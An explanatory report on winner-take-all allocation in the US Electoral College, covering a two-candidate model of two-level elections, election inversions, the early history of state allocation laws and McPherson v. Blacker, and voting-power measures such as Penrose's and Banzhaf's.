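# Winner-take-all state allocation in the US Electoral College and the quality of two-level election outcomes

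## How state results are combined into a national winner

The Electoral College is the body of 538 electors who formally choose the president and vice president of the United States. In November, voters in each state choose electors, who then vote for president in December. Almost every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate with the most votes in that state. Under this winner-take-all rule, a presidential election is decided by adding up some fifty state victories, which carry very different numbers of electoral votes.

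Elections of this kind have two levels, with people voting inside groups and the groups' results deciding the outcome. Social choice theorists, who study mathematically how individual preferences become a joint decision, have worked on such elections since the 1940s, partly because the candidate with fewer votes nationwide can win, as Donald Trump did in 2016. That can't happen in a single national count between two candidates. Political scientists call such an election an inversion. How often inversions happen, and how much harm they do, depends on how states turn votes into electoral votes.

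### Electoral votes and who allocates them

Each state has one electoral vote for each of its seats in the House of Representatives and two for its senators. With 435 House seats and 100 Senate seats, the states have 535 votes in total. The Twenty-third Amendment gives Washington, DC, as many electors as it would have if it were a state, but no more than the least populous state has. DC therefore has three, which brings the total to 538, and a candidate needs a majority of 270 to win. The National Archives' *Distribution of Electoral Votes* lists 54 votes for California, 40 for Texas and 30 for Florida in 2024 and 2028, and three each for Wyoming, Vermont and a few others. A state's weight at this second level is its number of electoral votes.

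If no candidate wins 270 electoral votes, the House chooses the president, with each state's delegation casting one vote (Congressional Research Service, *The Electoral College*, 2026). A 269–269 tie would lead to such a vote. Strömberg, in *The Electoral College* (2024), put the chance of a tie at 0.2 percent in 2020 and 0.6 percent in 2024.

The Constitution and the census determine the states' weights, but each state's legislature chooses the allocation rule. Under Article II each state appoints its electors "in such Manner as the Legislature thereof may direct", and in *McPherson v. Blacker* (1892; text on Justia) the Supreme Court read those words as putting no limit on the legislature's power over the method. Most states had chosen winner-take-all by the 1830s, and any state could drop it by passing a law before Election Day. Forty-eight states and Washington, DC, use it now. The National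 Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of California, where all 54 electoral votes go to the state's winner even if the result is 50.1 percent to 49.9.

Maine and Nebraska use the district rule instead. The winner of each congressional district gets one electoral vote and the statewide winner gets two. Under the pledge in FindLaw's *Nebraska Revised Statutes Chapter 32. Elections § 32-713*, Nebraska's at-large electors promise to vote for the state's winner and its district electors for their district's winner. In 2024 Kamala Harris won Maine and its first district while Trump won its second, so Maine split three to one. Nebraska gave Trump four votes and Harris one, and Trump won nationally by 312 to 226. The National Archives' *2024 Electoral College Results* describes both states as appointing electors "proportionally", which is misleading because a candidate with 49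 percent of the vote in every Nebraska district could win no electoral votes there.

### A model with two candidates

*The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2022) gives the whole procedure as one short formula, which the rest of this report uses with slightly different letters.

Call the candidates A and B. State i has weight w_i. Its margin t_i is the share of its voters preferring A minus the share preferring B, so it lies between −1 and +1. A 60 to 40 win for A is a margin of 0.2. The state's rule, f_i, turns that margin into a division of the state's weight, again expressed as A's share minus B's. If a state has 50 electoral votes and f_i(t_i) = 0.2, then A gets 30 and B gets 20, and A's lead from that state is 50 × 0.2 = 10. Add up the leads and look at the sign:

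winner = sign( w_1 f_1(t_1) + w_2 f_2(t_2) + … + w_n f_n(t_n) )

A wins if the sum is positive, and B wins if it is negative. If the sum is zero, a coin toss decides the winner in the model, whereas the House would decide in a real election.

The winner-take-all rule is f(t) = sign(t), so any lead becomes +1. The proportional rule, under which a state divides its electoral votes in proportion to its popular vote, is f(t) = t. A state could also mix the two, giving a fixed fraction of its weight to the statewide winner and dividing the rest proportionally.

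The district rule does not quite fit, because the outcome depends on where in the state the votes fall as well as on how many there are. This is easily fixed by treating each district as its own winner-take-all group. Maine's contribution is then 2 × sign(statewide margin) plus the signs of its two district margins. For 2024, counting Harris as A, this gives 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, which matches her lead in the state's three-to-one split of electoral votes.

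The model has no third candidates. It also lets states divide electoral votes into fractions, which is impossible in practice because each elector casts one whole vote. It assumes that electors vote as they pledged to, which is nearly harmless because, as Strömberg notes, faithless electors have never changed an outcome.

### Winning with a third of the votes

In a hypothetical election, five states each have 100 voters and one electoral vote. Candidate A wins three of the states by 51 to 49 and loses the other two by 90 to 10.

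| State | Votes for A | Votes for B | Margin t | Winner-take-all: sign(t) | Proportional: t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 49 | +0.02 | +1 | +0.02 |
| 2 | 51 | 49 | +0.02 | +1 | +0.02 |
| 3 | 51 | 49 | +0.02 | +1 | +0.02 |
| 4 | 10 | 90 | −0.80 | −1 | −0.80 |
| 5 | 10 | 90 | −0.80 | −1 | −0.80 |
| Total | 173 | 327 | | +1 | −1.54 |

A wins the election under winner-take-all, three electoral votes to two, with 173 of 500 popular votes (34.6 percent). B wins under the proportional rule, which gives B 3.27 electoral votes and A 1.73 from the same ballots.

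The candidates differ in where their supporters live as well as in how many they have. B's 147 votes in the first three states earned nothing. In each of the other two, B needed 51 votes and got 90, so 78 votes were surplus. In total, 225 of B's 327 votes had no effect on the result, compared with 20 of A's 173.

Nor did A need those 20. Without them A still wins, with 153 votes of 500, just under 31 percent. Miller (2011), in *Election Inversions by the U.S. Electoral College*, works out how far this can go. Suppose there are k equal states with n voters each, both odd numbers so that nothing ties. A candidate needs a bare majority of the states and a bare majority of the voters in each of them, which is (k + 1)/2 × (n + 1)/2 votes. As a share of all kn votes, that is

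¼ × (1 + 1/k) × (1 + 1/n)

With three states of three voters each, a candidate can win with four of the nine votes, or 44 percent. With 51 states of about a million voters each, the minimum is 25.5 percent. As the number of states and the number of voters in each state grow, the minimum falls toward a quarter, or half of the voters in half of the states, so the loser can have nearly three quarters of the national vote. Miller traces the observation to a passing remark by the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider in 1942 and a more formal treatment by Kenneth May in 1948. The same bound holds for states of different sizes, as long as each state's weight is proportional to the votes cast there.

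In the real Electoral College the weights are not in that proportion, so the minimum share of the popular vote needed to win changes. WGBH's *how to win the presidency with 23 percent of the popular vote* (2016) calculated it for the 2012 election. A candidate who won states in order from largest to smallest would have needed 27 percent of the popular vote, while one who started with the smallest would have needed only about 23 percent, because small states have more electoral votes per voter. *How Low Can the Popular Vote Go?* (Chartier, Danielson and colleagues, 2020) took the votes actually cast in each state, allowed Maine and Nebraska to split their electoral votes, and used an optimization program to find the smallest popular vote share that could win an electoral majority. That minimum was 22 percent for 2008 and just over 21 percent for 2012 and 2016.

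Nobody expects such an election, because the candidate would have to win every necessary state by a tiny margin and get no votes anywhere else. But the bounds give a rough idea of the relative size of the two effects. Winner-take-all alone lowers the minimum winning share from one half to about one quarter, and the mismatch between weights and votes lowers it by another three or four percentage points.

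### Weights, turnout and winner-take-all

The states in the five-state example had equal weights and equal turnout, so winner-take-all caused the whole gap between votes and outcome. In a real election, unequal weights, unequal turnout and winner-take-all all contribute, and people often conflate them in public debate.

The weights depart from population mainly because every state gets two votes for its senators, which make up two thirds of Wyoming's electoral votes and under 4 percent of California's. House seats also come in whole numbers, so rounding favors some states over others, and seat counts go out of date between censuses. The 2028 election will still use the 2020 census. Kennedy-Shaffer (2025), in *One Person, How Many Votes?*, separated the effect of the weights from turnout and winner-take-all by comparing the makeup of the population with its makeup when each state is weighted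 by its electoral votes. On 2020 figures, an urban resident had 0.916 times the representation of a rural one in the Electoral College, a much milder bias than in the Senate, where the figure was 0.657. The Electoral College bias was equivalent to adding almost 4.8 million rural residents and removing as many urban ones.

Unequal turnout would affect how much each vote counts even if electoral votes were exactly proportional to population. A state's electoral votes depend on its number of residents, including children and noncitizens, not on how many people vote. Miller gives an example from 1916, when women could vote for president in Illinois but not in New York. Illinois cast considerably more popular votes than New York but had 29 electoral votes to New York's 45. On the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, the economist Michael Geruso described a similar effect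 in the South after the Civil War. Black Americans counted fully toward apportionment, but severe suppression kept many of them from voting, which gave extra weight to the ballots that were cast.

Turnout also depends on the allocation rule. Strömberg cites estimates that the 2012 campaigns raised turnout by seven to eight percentage points in the states they targeted most. Hizen, Kikuchi and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping on the bandwagon and off the Titanic*, ran two-level elections as an experiment and found that supporters of the smaller camp voted less often than theory predicted, while supporters of the larger camp voted more often. Both effects were stronger under the proportional rule. Re-counting old ballots under a new rule therefore shows how the rule treats a given set of votes, but it is a poor guide to who would have won.

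With that caution, the 2016 election illustrates the effect of winner-take-all. Trump received no electoral votes for his 346,000 votes in New Hampshire, which Hillary Clinton carried by 0.4 points, and Clinton received none for her 2.3 million votes in Michigan, which Trump carried by 0.2 points. Strömberg estimates that roughly ten million more of Clinton's votes than Trump's were wasted, because Trump won several large states narrowly while Clinton won California, New York and Illinois by wide margins.

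Figures in Miller (2021), in *The 2016 and 2020 Presidential Elections in Historical and Theoretical Perspective*, make it possible to compare the effect of winner-take-all with that of state weights and turnout. In 2016, Hillary Clinton won 51.1 percent of the two-party vote, and the same share of the 538 electoral votes would be about 275. The proportional rule, applied with the actual weights and turnout, would have given her about 272.4, and winner-take-all in every state would have given her 233. Weights and turnout together therefore reduced her total by between two and three electoral votes, and winner-take-all reduced it by about 39. In 2020, Joe Biden would have received about 281 electoral votes for an exact match, 278.7 under the proportional rule and 306 under winner-take-all. Weights and turnout again reduced the total by two or three, but winner-take-all added about 27 for Biden,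 who had also won the popular vote.

Strömberg likewise finds that making each state's weight proportional to its voters would have left the average probability of an inversion between 1948 and 2020 almost unchanged. Researchers at the University of Texas told Life & Letters (2019) that removing each state's two Senate-based votes would change which party inversions tend to favor but would not make them rarer. Still, two or three electoral votes can decide a close election. George W. Bush won in 2000 with 271, but Miller calculates that Al Gore would have won with 225 of 436 if electoral votes had followed House seats alone.

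### Proportional votes, one president

"Proportional" can mean two things in this setting, and only one of them is available when voters are filling a single office.

If every state uses f(t) = t and has a weight proportional to the votes cast there, the electoral vote is proportional to the popular vote. A state's margin is A's votes minus B's, divided by all votes cast in the state. Multiplying it by the state's weight cancels the division and leaves A's lead in votes times a constant. The sum over the states is A's national lead times that constant, so an inversion cannot happen. With the actual weights, the electoral vote is only approximately proportional to the popular vote, which is why Miller finds that a Democrat would have needed about 50.5 percent of the two-party vote to win under the proportional rule in both 2016 and 2020.

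The presidency is a single office, so it cannot be divided in proportion to votes. In a parliament chosen by proportional representation, a party with 40 percent of the vote gets roughly 40 percent of the seats, and it can use them to bargain, amend and vote for years afterward. A presidential candidate with 40 percent of the electoral vote gets no share of power, even if every state allocates its electors proportionally. In the formula, the proportional rule removes the sign function inside each state, but the outer one, which picks the national winner, stays whatever the states do. The rule can still improve the chance that the winner is the candidate more people voted for.

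By Miller's figures, if states had divided their electoral votes proportionally between the two major parties in 2016, Clinton would have won the whole presidency with 272.4 electoral votes, barely half of the total. If minor candidates had also received their proportional shares, she could easily have fallen below 270. The House would then have chosen the president, with one vote per state, the same for Wyoming as for California.

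## 1789 to 1892: how the states came to use winner-take-all

The Constitutional Convention of 1787 let each state decide how to choose its electors because the delegates could not agree on a method. On June 2 James Wilson of Pennsylvania moved that voters choose the electors in districts. His wording appears in *Article 2, Section 1, Clauses 2 and 3* of The Founders' Constitution, a collection of documents from the period. The delegates declined to take up his plan, voted down a direct popular vote, and adopted and then dropped a choice by state legislatures. Chief Justice Fuller reviewed this history in the U.S. Supreme Court's *McPherson v. Blacker* and concluded that the final text reconciled the delegates by letting each legislature choose its own method.

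### The first elections

Ten states took part in the first presidential election, in 1789, and they used six methods. Legislatures picked the electors in Connecticut, Georgia and South Carolina, and the governor and his council picked them in New Jersey. Virginia's voters elected one elector in each of twelve districts, and Delaware's voters elected one in each of three counties. Massachusetts voters put forward two candidates in each congressional district, and the legislature chose between them. New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Maryland held a statewide vote for all their electors, a method then called the general ticket. New York cast no electoral votes because rival parties controlled the two houses of its legislature and could not agree on a procedure.

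These details come from the *History of the Electoral College* chapter of Every Vote Equal, a book that argues for a national popular vote but cites the state laws themselves. The chapter lists twelve methods of choosing electors. In one unusual method, used in Tennessee in 1796, the legislature named a few citizens in each of three regions and had each group pick an elector, to give the public "as little trouble" as possible.

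The general ticket was the early form of winner-take-all, but it did not always give all of a state's electoral votes to one side. Voters chose electors individually, so Pennsylvanians in 1796 had to write out fifteen names. The vote was so close that thirteen electors supporting one candidate won along with two supporting the other.

In his *Speech in the Federal Convention on Control of Congressional Elections*, James Madison warned that a legislature's choice between district and statewide voting could affect who won seats in Congress. But in an October 1788 letter, included in The Founders' Constitution's *Article 1, Section 2, Clause 1*, he thought it perhaps desirable that "various modes should be tried" to find the best one.

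The table counts states by how they chose their electors, using the state-by-state list in *Every Vote Equal*. States that elected most of their electors in districts count as district states. "Other" covers New Jersey and Massachusetts in 1789, Tennessee's regional groups, and Vermont, where the governor, his council and the state house chose the electors together.

| Election | States taking part | Winner-take-all | Legislature | Districts | Other |
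|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1789 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1796 | 16 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 1800 | 16 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 1808 | 17 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 1824 | 24 | 12 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 1828 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1832 | 24 | 22 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1836 | 26 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

FairVote's *Why James Madison Wanted to Change the Way We Vote For President* has the same winner-take-all counts for 1800, 1808 and 1836. The sources disagree about some states. The U.S. Supreme Court listed Indiana as a district state in 1824 and 1828, which would lower the winner-take-all counts for those years by one. Either way, 1828 was the first election in which most states used winner-take-all.

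### Virginia's change of rule

The method had mattered little while George Washington was the unanimous choice for president. In 1796 John Adams, a Federalist, beat Thomas Jefferson, a Republican (his party later became the Democrats), by 71 electoral votes to 68. Virginia and North Carolina strongly favored Jefferson, but both chose electors by district, and Adams won one district in each. If Jefferson had taken every vote in the two states, he would have won by 70 to 69, as Every Vote Equal points out.

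That calculation depends on one unexpected vote and on Maryland keeping its districts. One of Jefferson's 68 votes came from Samuel Miles, a Pennsylvania Federalist whose party expected him to vote for Adams. Had Miles done so, Jefferson would have lost by 70 to 69 even with both southern states voting as blocs. Maryland also used districts, and Jefferson got four votes there to Adams's seven. If Maryland had voted as a bloc too, he would probably have lost more votes there than he gained in the other two states.

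Virginia's Republicans had further reason to worry after Federalists won eight of the state's 19 congressional races in 1798. In September 1799 Charles Pinckney, a Jefferson supporter from South Carolina, wrote to Madison that "this is no time for qualms" and urged that Virginia's legislature choose the electors itself.

On January 12, 1800, Jefferson argued for abandoning districts in a letter to James Monroe, Virginia's governor. He granted that districts would be best if every state used them. But ten states chose electors through their legislatures or by general ticket, and he thought it "folly & worse than folly" for the other six not to do the same. (His figures fit the methods of 1796, with Vermont among the ten and Tennessee among the six.) In the ten states, which included Connecticut, the minority party got no electors. Virginia used districts, so its Federalist minority could still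 win some electors and add to the party's national total.

Jefferson then compared dividing the country into 16 districts, one for each state, with dividing it into 137. He expected the smaller districts to represent opinion more exactly, but he thought a mixture of large and small ones could produce a result "very different" from the sentiment of the whole people. This objection to a mixed system is valid whichever party gains. It also supports a uniform rule, which Virginia had no power to impose on the other states.

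The legislature passed a general ticket law six days later, and Monroe signed it two days after that. In the preamble, the legislators described the law as a stopgap until a constitutional amendment set a uniform method. They wrote that under the old law a candidate could win against the will of a majority of the country and of the state.

Republicans defended the change in a broadside, *A Vindication of the General Ticket Law*, with arithmetic that matches the two-level model. If Virginia's 21 electoral votes split eleven to ten by district, the state would add a net one vote to its candidate's lead, while Delaware could add three. Voting as a bloc, Virginia would add 21. The *Virginia Federalist* replied that the law would deprive at least a third of Virginia's citizens of a vote for president. Federalists campaigned against the law in that April's legislative elections and lost.

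### How other states responded

Massachusetts had given Adams all sixteen of its votes in 1796, but the Federalists feared losing as many as two districts in 1800, so the Federalist legislature abolished the district vote and appointed the electors itself. New Hampshire's Federalists and Georgia's Republicans also ended the popular vote for electors and had the legislature choose them. In Pennsylvania, where each party controlled one house, the legislature split the electors eight to seven.

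New York's parties swapped positions on district elections within a few months. While Federalists controlled the legislature, they defeated a Republican proposal to choose electors by district. Republicans then won the spring legislative elections, so the incoming legislature would give Jefferson all twelve electors. On May 7 Alexander Hamilton, a Federalist, urged Governor John Jay to recall the outgoing legislature before its term ended so that it could adopt a district vote. The historian John Ferling estimates that this would have saved nine or ten electors for the Federalists. Jay, also a Federalist, refused, and noted on the letter that this was "a measure for party purposes which it would not become me to adopt."

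Jefferson won by 73 to 65. Moving New York's twelve votes to Adams would have reversed the result. Virginia's new law changed the outcome only if Jefferson would have lost at least four of the state's electors under the district system. Losing four would have produced a 69–69 tie, and losing five would have put Adams ahead. The Federalists had won only one of Virginia's 21 elector districts in 1796, although their gains in 1798 make five wins conceivable.

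### State influence and party advantage

Two motives could explain a law like Virginia's. A state's majority may want the state's full weight behind its candidate, as the *Vindication* argued, or the party in power may want more electors. When that party expects to win the statewide vote, both motives favor winner-take-all, so Virginia's choice is not evidence for one over the other. Pinckney's letter and the timing suggest party advantage was at least part of the reason.

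Other states provide clearer evidence of party motives. New Hampshire and Georgia already used winner-take-all in 1796, so switching to a choice by the legislature did not increase their weight, but it did protect the ruling party from losing the popular vote. Hamilton's plan would have reduced New York's influence, replacing a twelve-vote lead for one candidate with a lead of six or eight for the other, and only his party stood to gain. In the letter where he argued for the general ticket, Jefferson also reported, without objection, that New York's Republicans were confident of winning the next legislature and so would not agree to any popular vote for electors.

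The later spread of winner-take-all is harder to attribute to party tactics alone. According to *Every Vote Equal*, of the 25 states that used it in 1836, nine had switched from districts, twelve had switched from a choice by the legislature (counting Vermont's committee), and four had used it since their first election. The nine gave up a method that could split their electoral votes, but the twelve could usually deliver a united vote already. In those twelve, the switch let citizens choose the electors, so the rise of winner-take-all was partly a move toward popular voting. Robert Ross, in an article in *Publius*, finds that supporters also began to defend winner-take-all on principle in the 1820s, as the method that best represented state majorities.

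Madison attributed a more defensive motive to the states in an August 1823 letter to George Hay, which National Popular Vote, the campaign group behind the popular vote compact, quotes in *MYTH*. He wrote that states had given up districts as "the only expedient for baffling the policy" of the states that had abandoned them first. Jefferson had reasoned the same way in 1800. Kikuchi and Koriyama later proved in their model that winner-take-all is each state's best choice whatever the other states do.

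### Madison and the district amendments

Madison was one of the electors chosen under Virginia's general ticket, according to the list in Wythepedia's *National Intelligencer, and Washington Advertiser, 26 November 1800*. By 1823 he wanted a constitutional amendment requiring every state to use districts. He told Hay that districts had been "mostly, if not exclusively in view" when the Constitution was framed. That is doubtful, since the Convention had voted not to take up Wilson's district plan, and Madison's letter of 1788 shows he was content to see several methods tried.

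His other argument, which does not depend on what the framers intended, was that districts would weaken parties based on geography. He compared states voting as blocs to a string of beads, each separate from the next. Districts would tie states together, because parts of one state would vote with like-minded parts of others.

Members of Congress proposed such amendments repeatedly, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in 1892. They raised the idea during work on the Twelfth Amendment, which in 1804 gave electors separate votes for president and vice president. A district proposal failed in 1813. In December 1816 one won a majority in the House but not the two-thirds that a constitutional amendment needs. The Senate acted favorably on the idea in 1818, 1819 and 1822. Four members introduced versions in December 1823, but none of these proposals passed Congress. In 1874 a Senate committee recommended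 another district amendment, under which each district would have cast one presidential vote, but Congress took no action.

The two-thirds requirement was the immediate obstacle, and the states' competing interests made it harder to meet. Large states had the most bloc power to lose from districts, and small states had an equal vote whenever the House chose the president. Madison suggested to Hay that Congress adopt districts and end the equal House vote at the same time, so that the first change would help reconcile small states to the second. He also worried about party calculation, and in his 1826 letter *To Robert Taylor* he proposed that any amendment take effect only after the next election, so that "temporary considerations" could not influence it.

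### Michigan's district law in the Supreme Court

In 1891 Michigan became a test of whether a state could still go back to districts. Democrats had won temporary control of the normally Republican state in the 1890 election, and they replaced winner-take-all with a district law to split its electoral vote, according to *Gaping Gaps in the History of the Independent State Legislature Doctrine*. Each of the twelve congressional districts would choose one elector, and the eastern and western halves of the state would choose one each. Maine and Nebraska today instead give their two extra electors to the statewide winner. A Michigan voter who had previously helped choose all fourteen electors would now vote for two. Since the law could only reduce Michigan's influence as a bloc, it is hard to explain except by party advantage.

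William McPherson and other candidates for elector sued Robert Blacker, Michigan's secretary of state, to block the law. They argued first that when Article II tells each "State" to appoint electors, it means the state acting as a unit, not fourteen separate districts. Second, they argued that the Fourteenth Amendment, which mentions a right to vote for presidential electors, protected their existing right to vote for all fourteen. They also pointed out that the law had electors meet on a different day from the one Congress had set.

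The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law on October 17, 1892, and filed its full opinion on November 7, the day before the election. On Article II, Fuller reasoned that a state acts through its legislature. If the legislature could appoint the electors itself, as many had, it could also let voters choose them by any method it prescribed, including districts. The combined result would still be the state's appointment. He compared this with the House's procedure for choosing a president, in which a state casts one vote decided by representatives from separate districts.

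Fuller relied on past practice to resolve any doubt left by the wording. States had used many methods since 1789, and no one had challenged their right to do so in court. He concluded that legislatures kept the power to choose other methods even though nearly all states had used winner-take-all for sixty years and electors no longer exercised the independent judgment the framers had expected.

The court also rejected the Fourteenth Amendment claim. The amendment reduces a state's representation in Congress if the state denies eligible men a vote in an election for electors, but Fuller read this as protecting voting rights as state law defined them, not as requiring one method of election. He reasoned that districts treated citizens equally because every citizen had the same right to vote. The act's date for the electors' meeting conflicted with federal law, so the court struck out the date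 and left the rest of the act in force.

Fuller wrongly stated that legislatures appointed the electors of New Jersey and Delaware in 1789. *Every Vote Equal* corrects both errors using the original laws and newspapers. *Gaping Gaps* calls his survey "highly selective" and objects to its later influence, but considers the case itself easy. The two errors do not weaken the ruling, because the corrected record shows even more variety in how states chose electors.

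McPherson's lawyers had also attacked the motive behind the law, calling it "a mad desire for temporary power", and attributed the early district laws to the same motive. Fuller answered that the question was one of power, not policy. States remained free to return to districts, but few did. National Popular Vote notes that no more than one state departed from winner-take-all in any presidential election between 1832 and 1992.

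## 1946 to 2004: how much influence one vote has in each state

Virginia's Republicans in 1800 were calculating their state's power. A single voter's power is harder to calculate, because a larger state casts a larger bloc of electoral votes but has more people sharing control of it. Whether a Californian's vote has more influence than a Vermonter's depends on which effect is stronger, and that depends on whether large states have closer elections than small ones, which can be checked against election returns.

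Voting power is the probability that one voter's ballot changes the national result. For that to happen, the rest of the voter's state must split evenly and the state's electoral votes must decide the presidency. Miller calls such a ballot "doubly decisive" in *A Priori Voting Power When One Vote Counts in Two Ways*. Under the random voting model, in which every voter tosses a fair coin, the two events are independent, so voting power is the product of their probabilities.

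### Penrose's square root

Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, worked out the first of these probabilities in 1946. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2018) places his paper in the debate over a successor to the League of Nations. Penrose wanted to know how many votes each country should have in a world assembly for every citizen to have equal influence.

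Take a state with n voters, where n is odd. One ballot decides the state if the other n − 1 voters split evenly. Those voters can vote in 2^(n−1) ways, all equally likely, so the probability is the number of even splits divided by that total:

P(one vote decides the state) = (n − 1)! / [ ((n − 1)/2)! × ((n − 1)/2)! × 2^(n−1) ]

With three voters this is 2/4, with five it is 6/16, and with nine it is 70/256, or 27 percent. For large n, Stirling's formula replaces each factorial m! with √(2πm) × (m/e)^m. Nearly everything cancels, leaving

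P(one vote decides the state) ≈ √( 2 / (πn) )

A voter in a state of one million voters therefore has about one chance in 1,250 of deciding the state, and a voter in a state of four million has about one in 2,500. Quadrupling the number of voters only halves the chance because the results are spread over only twice as many possible leads. If each vote is a coin toss, the winner's lead is typically about a thousand votes in the smaller state and about two thousand in the larger one.

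Penrose concluded that a nation of 400 million should have ten times the votes of a nation of 4 million, not a hundred times.

### Banzhaf's figures for the states

John Banzhaf, a lawyer with an engineering degree, applied the same reasoning to the Electoral College while Congress was considering proposals to replace it, and presented his results to a Senate subcommittee in July 1967. *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (Banzhaf 1968) defined a voter's power as the fraction of all possible voting combinations in which that voter could change the outcome by switching their vote. Counting every combination equally amounts to assuming that people vote at random.

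Banzhaf used a computer to go through the ways the other states could cast their electoral votes and count those in which a given state's bloc would decide the winner. He then multiplied that count by a voter's chance of deciding the state's result, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the state's population.

He showed with a small example why blocs help their members. Suppose three voters in a larger electorate must cast all three of their votes for whichever side most of them prefer. Each casts the deciding vote within the bloc half the time, and half of three votes is 1.5, which is more than the single vote an independent voter controls. The figure rises to 1.88 in a bloc of five and 2.46 in a bloc of nine, because each member's chance of deciding the bloc's vote falls more slowly than the bloc's number of votes grows.

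The table gives some of his results, scaled so that voters in Washington, DC, have a power of 1.

| State | Population, 1960 | Electoral votes | Relative voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 16,782,304 | 43 | 3.312 |
| California | 15,717,204 | 40 | 3.162 |
| Pennsylvania | 11,319,366 | 29 | 2.638 |
| Alaska | 226,167 | 3 | 1.838 |
| Massachusetts | 5,148,578 | 14 | 1.834 |
| Nebraska | 1,411,330 | 5 | 1.231 |
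| Maine | 969,265 | 4 | 1.186 |
| Washington, DC | 763,956 | 3 | 1.000 |

The figure in Banzhaf's title is high partly because of DC, which had more people than several states with four electoral votes but was limited to three. A New Yorker had 2.79 times the voting power of a voter in Maine, the least favored state.

New York had 74 times Alaska's population, so a New Yorker had about one ninth of an Alaskan's chance of deciding their own state's result. But New York had 14 times as many electoral votes. Fourteen divided by nine favors the New Yorker, and the full calculation, which accounts for very large blocs deciding the election slightly more often than their size suggests, gives a New Yorker 1.8 times an Alaskan's power. The two electoral votes each state gets for its senators helped Alaska a great deal. Without them, New York would have had 41 electoral votes to Alaska's one, and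 its voters would have had roughly five times the power. The two extra votes put Alaskans level with voters in Massachusetts, but states such as Maine and Nebraska were too big to gain much from them and too small to gain much from bloc voting.

This contradicted what many people believed. The National Grange, a farmers' organization, had defended the Electoral College in 1967 because it thought the system favored rural states. Delaware, by contrast, had asked the Supreme Court in 1966 to outlaw winner-take-all as unfair to small states, and its brief used some of Banzhaf's techniques. The court declined to hear the case. Senator Birch Bayh of Indiana cited Banzhaf's figures in his *Comment* (1968) to argue for a direct national vote.

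In *Voting Power in the U.S. Electoral College*, Miller (2007) repeated the calculation with the electoral votes apportioned after the 2000 census. He assumed that the same share of the population votes in every state.

| Voter in | Voters | Chance of deciding the state | Chance that the state decides the nation | Voting power | Relative to Montana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana | 393,000 | 1 in 785 | 2.3% | 1 in 34,600 | 1.00 |
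| New Hampshire | 537,000 | 1 in 919 | 3.0% | 1 in 30,300 | 1.14 |
| Ohio | 4.9 million | 1 in 2,780 | 15.3% | 1 in 18,200 | 1.90 |
| California | 14.7 million | 1 in 4,810 | 47.5% | 1 in 10,100 | 3.41 |
| A direct national vote | 122.3 million | n/a | n/a | 1 in 13,900 | 2.49 |

California had 18 times as many electoral votes as Montana and was 21 times as likely to decide the election. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the Constitutional Convention, had complained of such an effect in 1787, arguing that Virginia, with ten House members to Delaware's one, would have more than ten times Delaware's power. Miller (2009), in *A Priori Voting Power and the U.S. Electoral College*, thinks Martin was right in theory but that the effect was small even among thirteen states. He also finds that without the two-vote bonus each state receives, a Californian would have about ten times as much power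 as a Montanan.

In a small voting body, a member's power can be far out of proportion to its votes. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, give the example of four members with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Any two of the first three make a majority, so those three have equal power and the member with two votes has none. The Electoral College has 51 blocs of many sizes, so such mismatches hardly arise, and they find that a state's chance of deciding the election is proportional to its electoral votes to within 10 percent. A voter's power under random voting is therefore roughly a constant times w/√n, where w is the state's number of electoral votes and n is its number of voters.

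The last row of Miller's table shows that only Californians would lose voting power under a direct national vote. If everyone votes by coin toss, no other rule gives voters more power on average. Gelman and colleagues sketch the proof. A voter's power in this case equals twice the probability that the voter's candidate wins, minus one. A direct vote always elects the candidate chosen by more voters, so it maximizes the average of that probability and therefore average power.

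### The Shapley–Shubik index

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had published another measure of power in 1954. In their index, voters join a coalition one at a time in random order, and a voter's power is how often that voter completes the majority.

Suppose one member of a council has three votes and four others have one each, so that four votes win. If the members join a coalition one at a time in random order, the large member completes the majority unless she joins first or last, so her Shapley–Shubik index is 3/5. Her Banzhaf power is 7/8, because she decides the outcome in all but 2 of the 16 possible combinations of the other members' votes, the two in which all four agree.

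The two answers correspond to different assumptions about how alike the voters are. Suppose every voter favors candidate A with the same probability p, and p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. When p is high or low, voters tend to favor the same candidate, so the four small members agree two times in five instead of one time in eight. The large member decides the outcome the other three times in five, which equals her Shapley–Shubik index. This equality holds for any set of weights.

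The choice of index makes little difference to the states' measured power. In Miller's 2007 figures, California has 11.0 percent of all power by the Shapley–Shubik index and 11.4 percent by the Banzhaf index, compared with 10.2 percent of the electoral votes. Banzhaf computed the states' power with both indices and got much the same results.

Among the voters of one state, however, the assumption makes a large difference. If each state has its own p, drawn in the same way, then every possible vote total is equally likely and the chance of an even split is 1/n. In a state of a million voters that is one in a million, compared with one in 1,250 under Penrose's model. This is essentially the uniform margin model. Voting power is then proportional to w/n, and the advantage shifts to small states because they have more electoral votes per person.

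So the mathematics alone can't determine which states the Electoral College favors. Both models treat the candidates alike and the voters within a state alike, but they make different assumptions about how strongly votes within a state are correlated.

### Do large states have closer elections?

The disagreement comes down to one quantity. For any large electorate,

P(one vote decides the state) ≈ p(½) / n

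where p(½) is the probability density of A's vote share at one half, or roughly how common near-ties are. Under random voting, vote shares bunch more tightly around one half as the state grows, so p(½) rises with √n and the chance of being decisive falls only with √n. If large states are no closer than small ones, p(½) is constant and the chance falls with n.

Under the random voting model, the two candidates' shares in a state with a million voters typically differ by about 0.1 percentage points. Real elections are almost never that close. Banzhaf's ratios could still be right if all states were less close than the model predicts by the same factor, because the ratios depend on how closeness varies with state size. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) set out to measure that relationship in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*.

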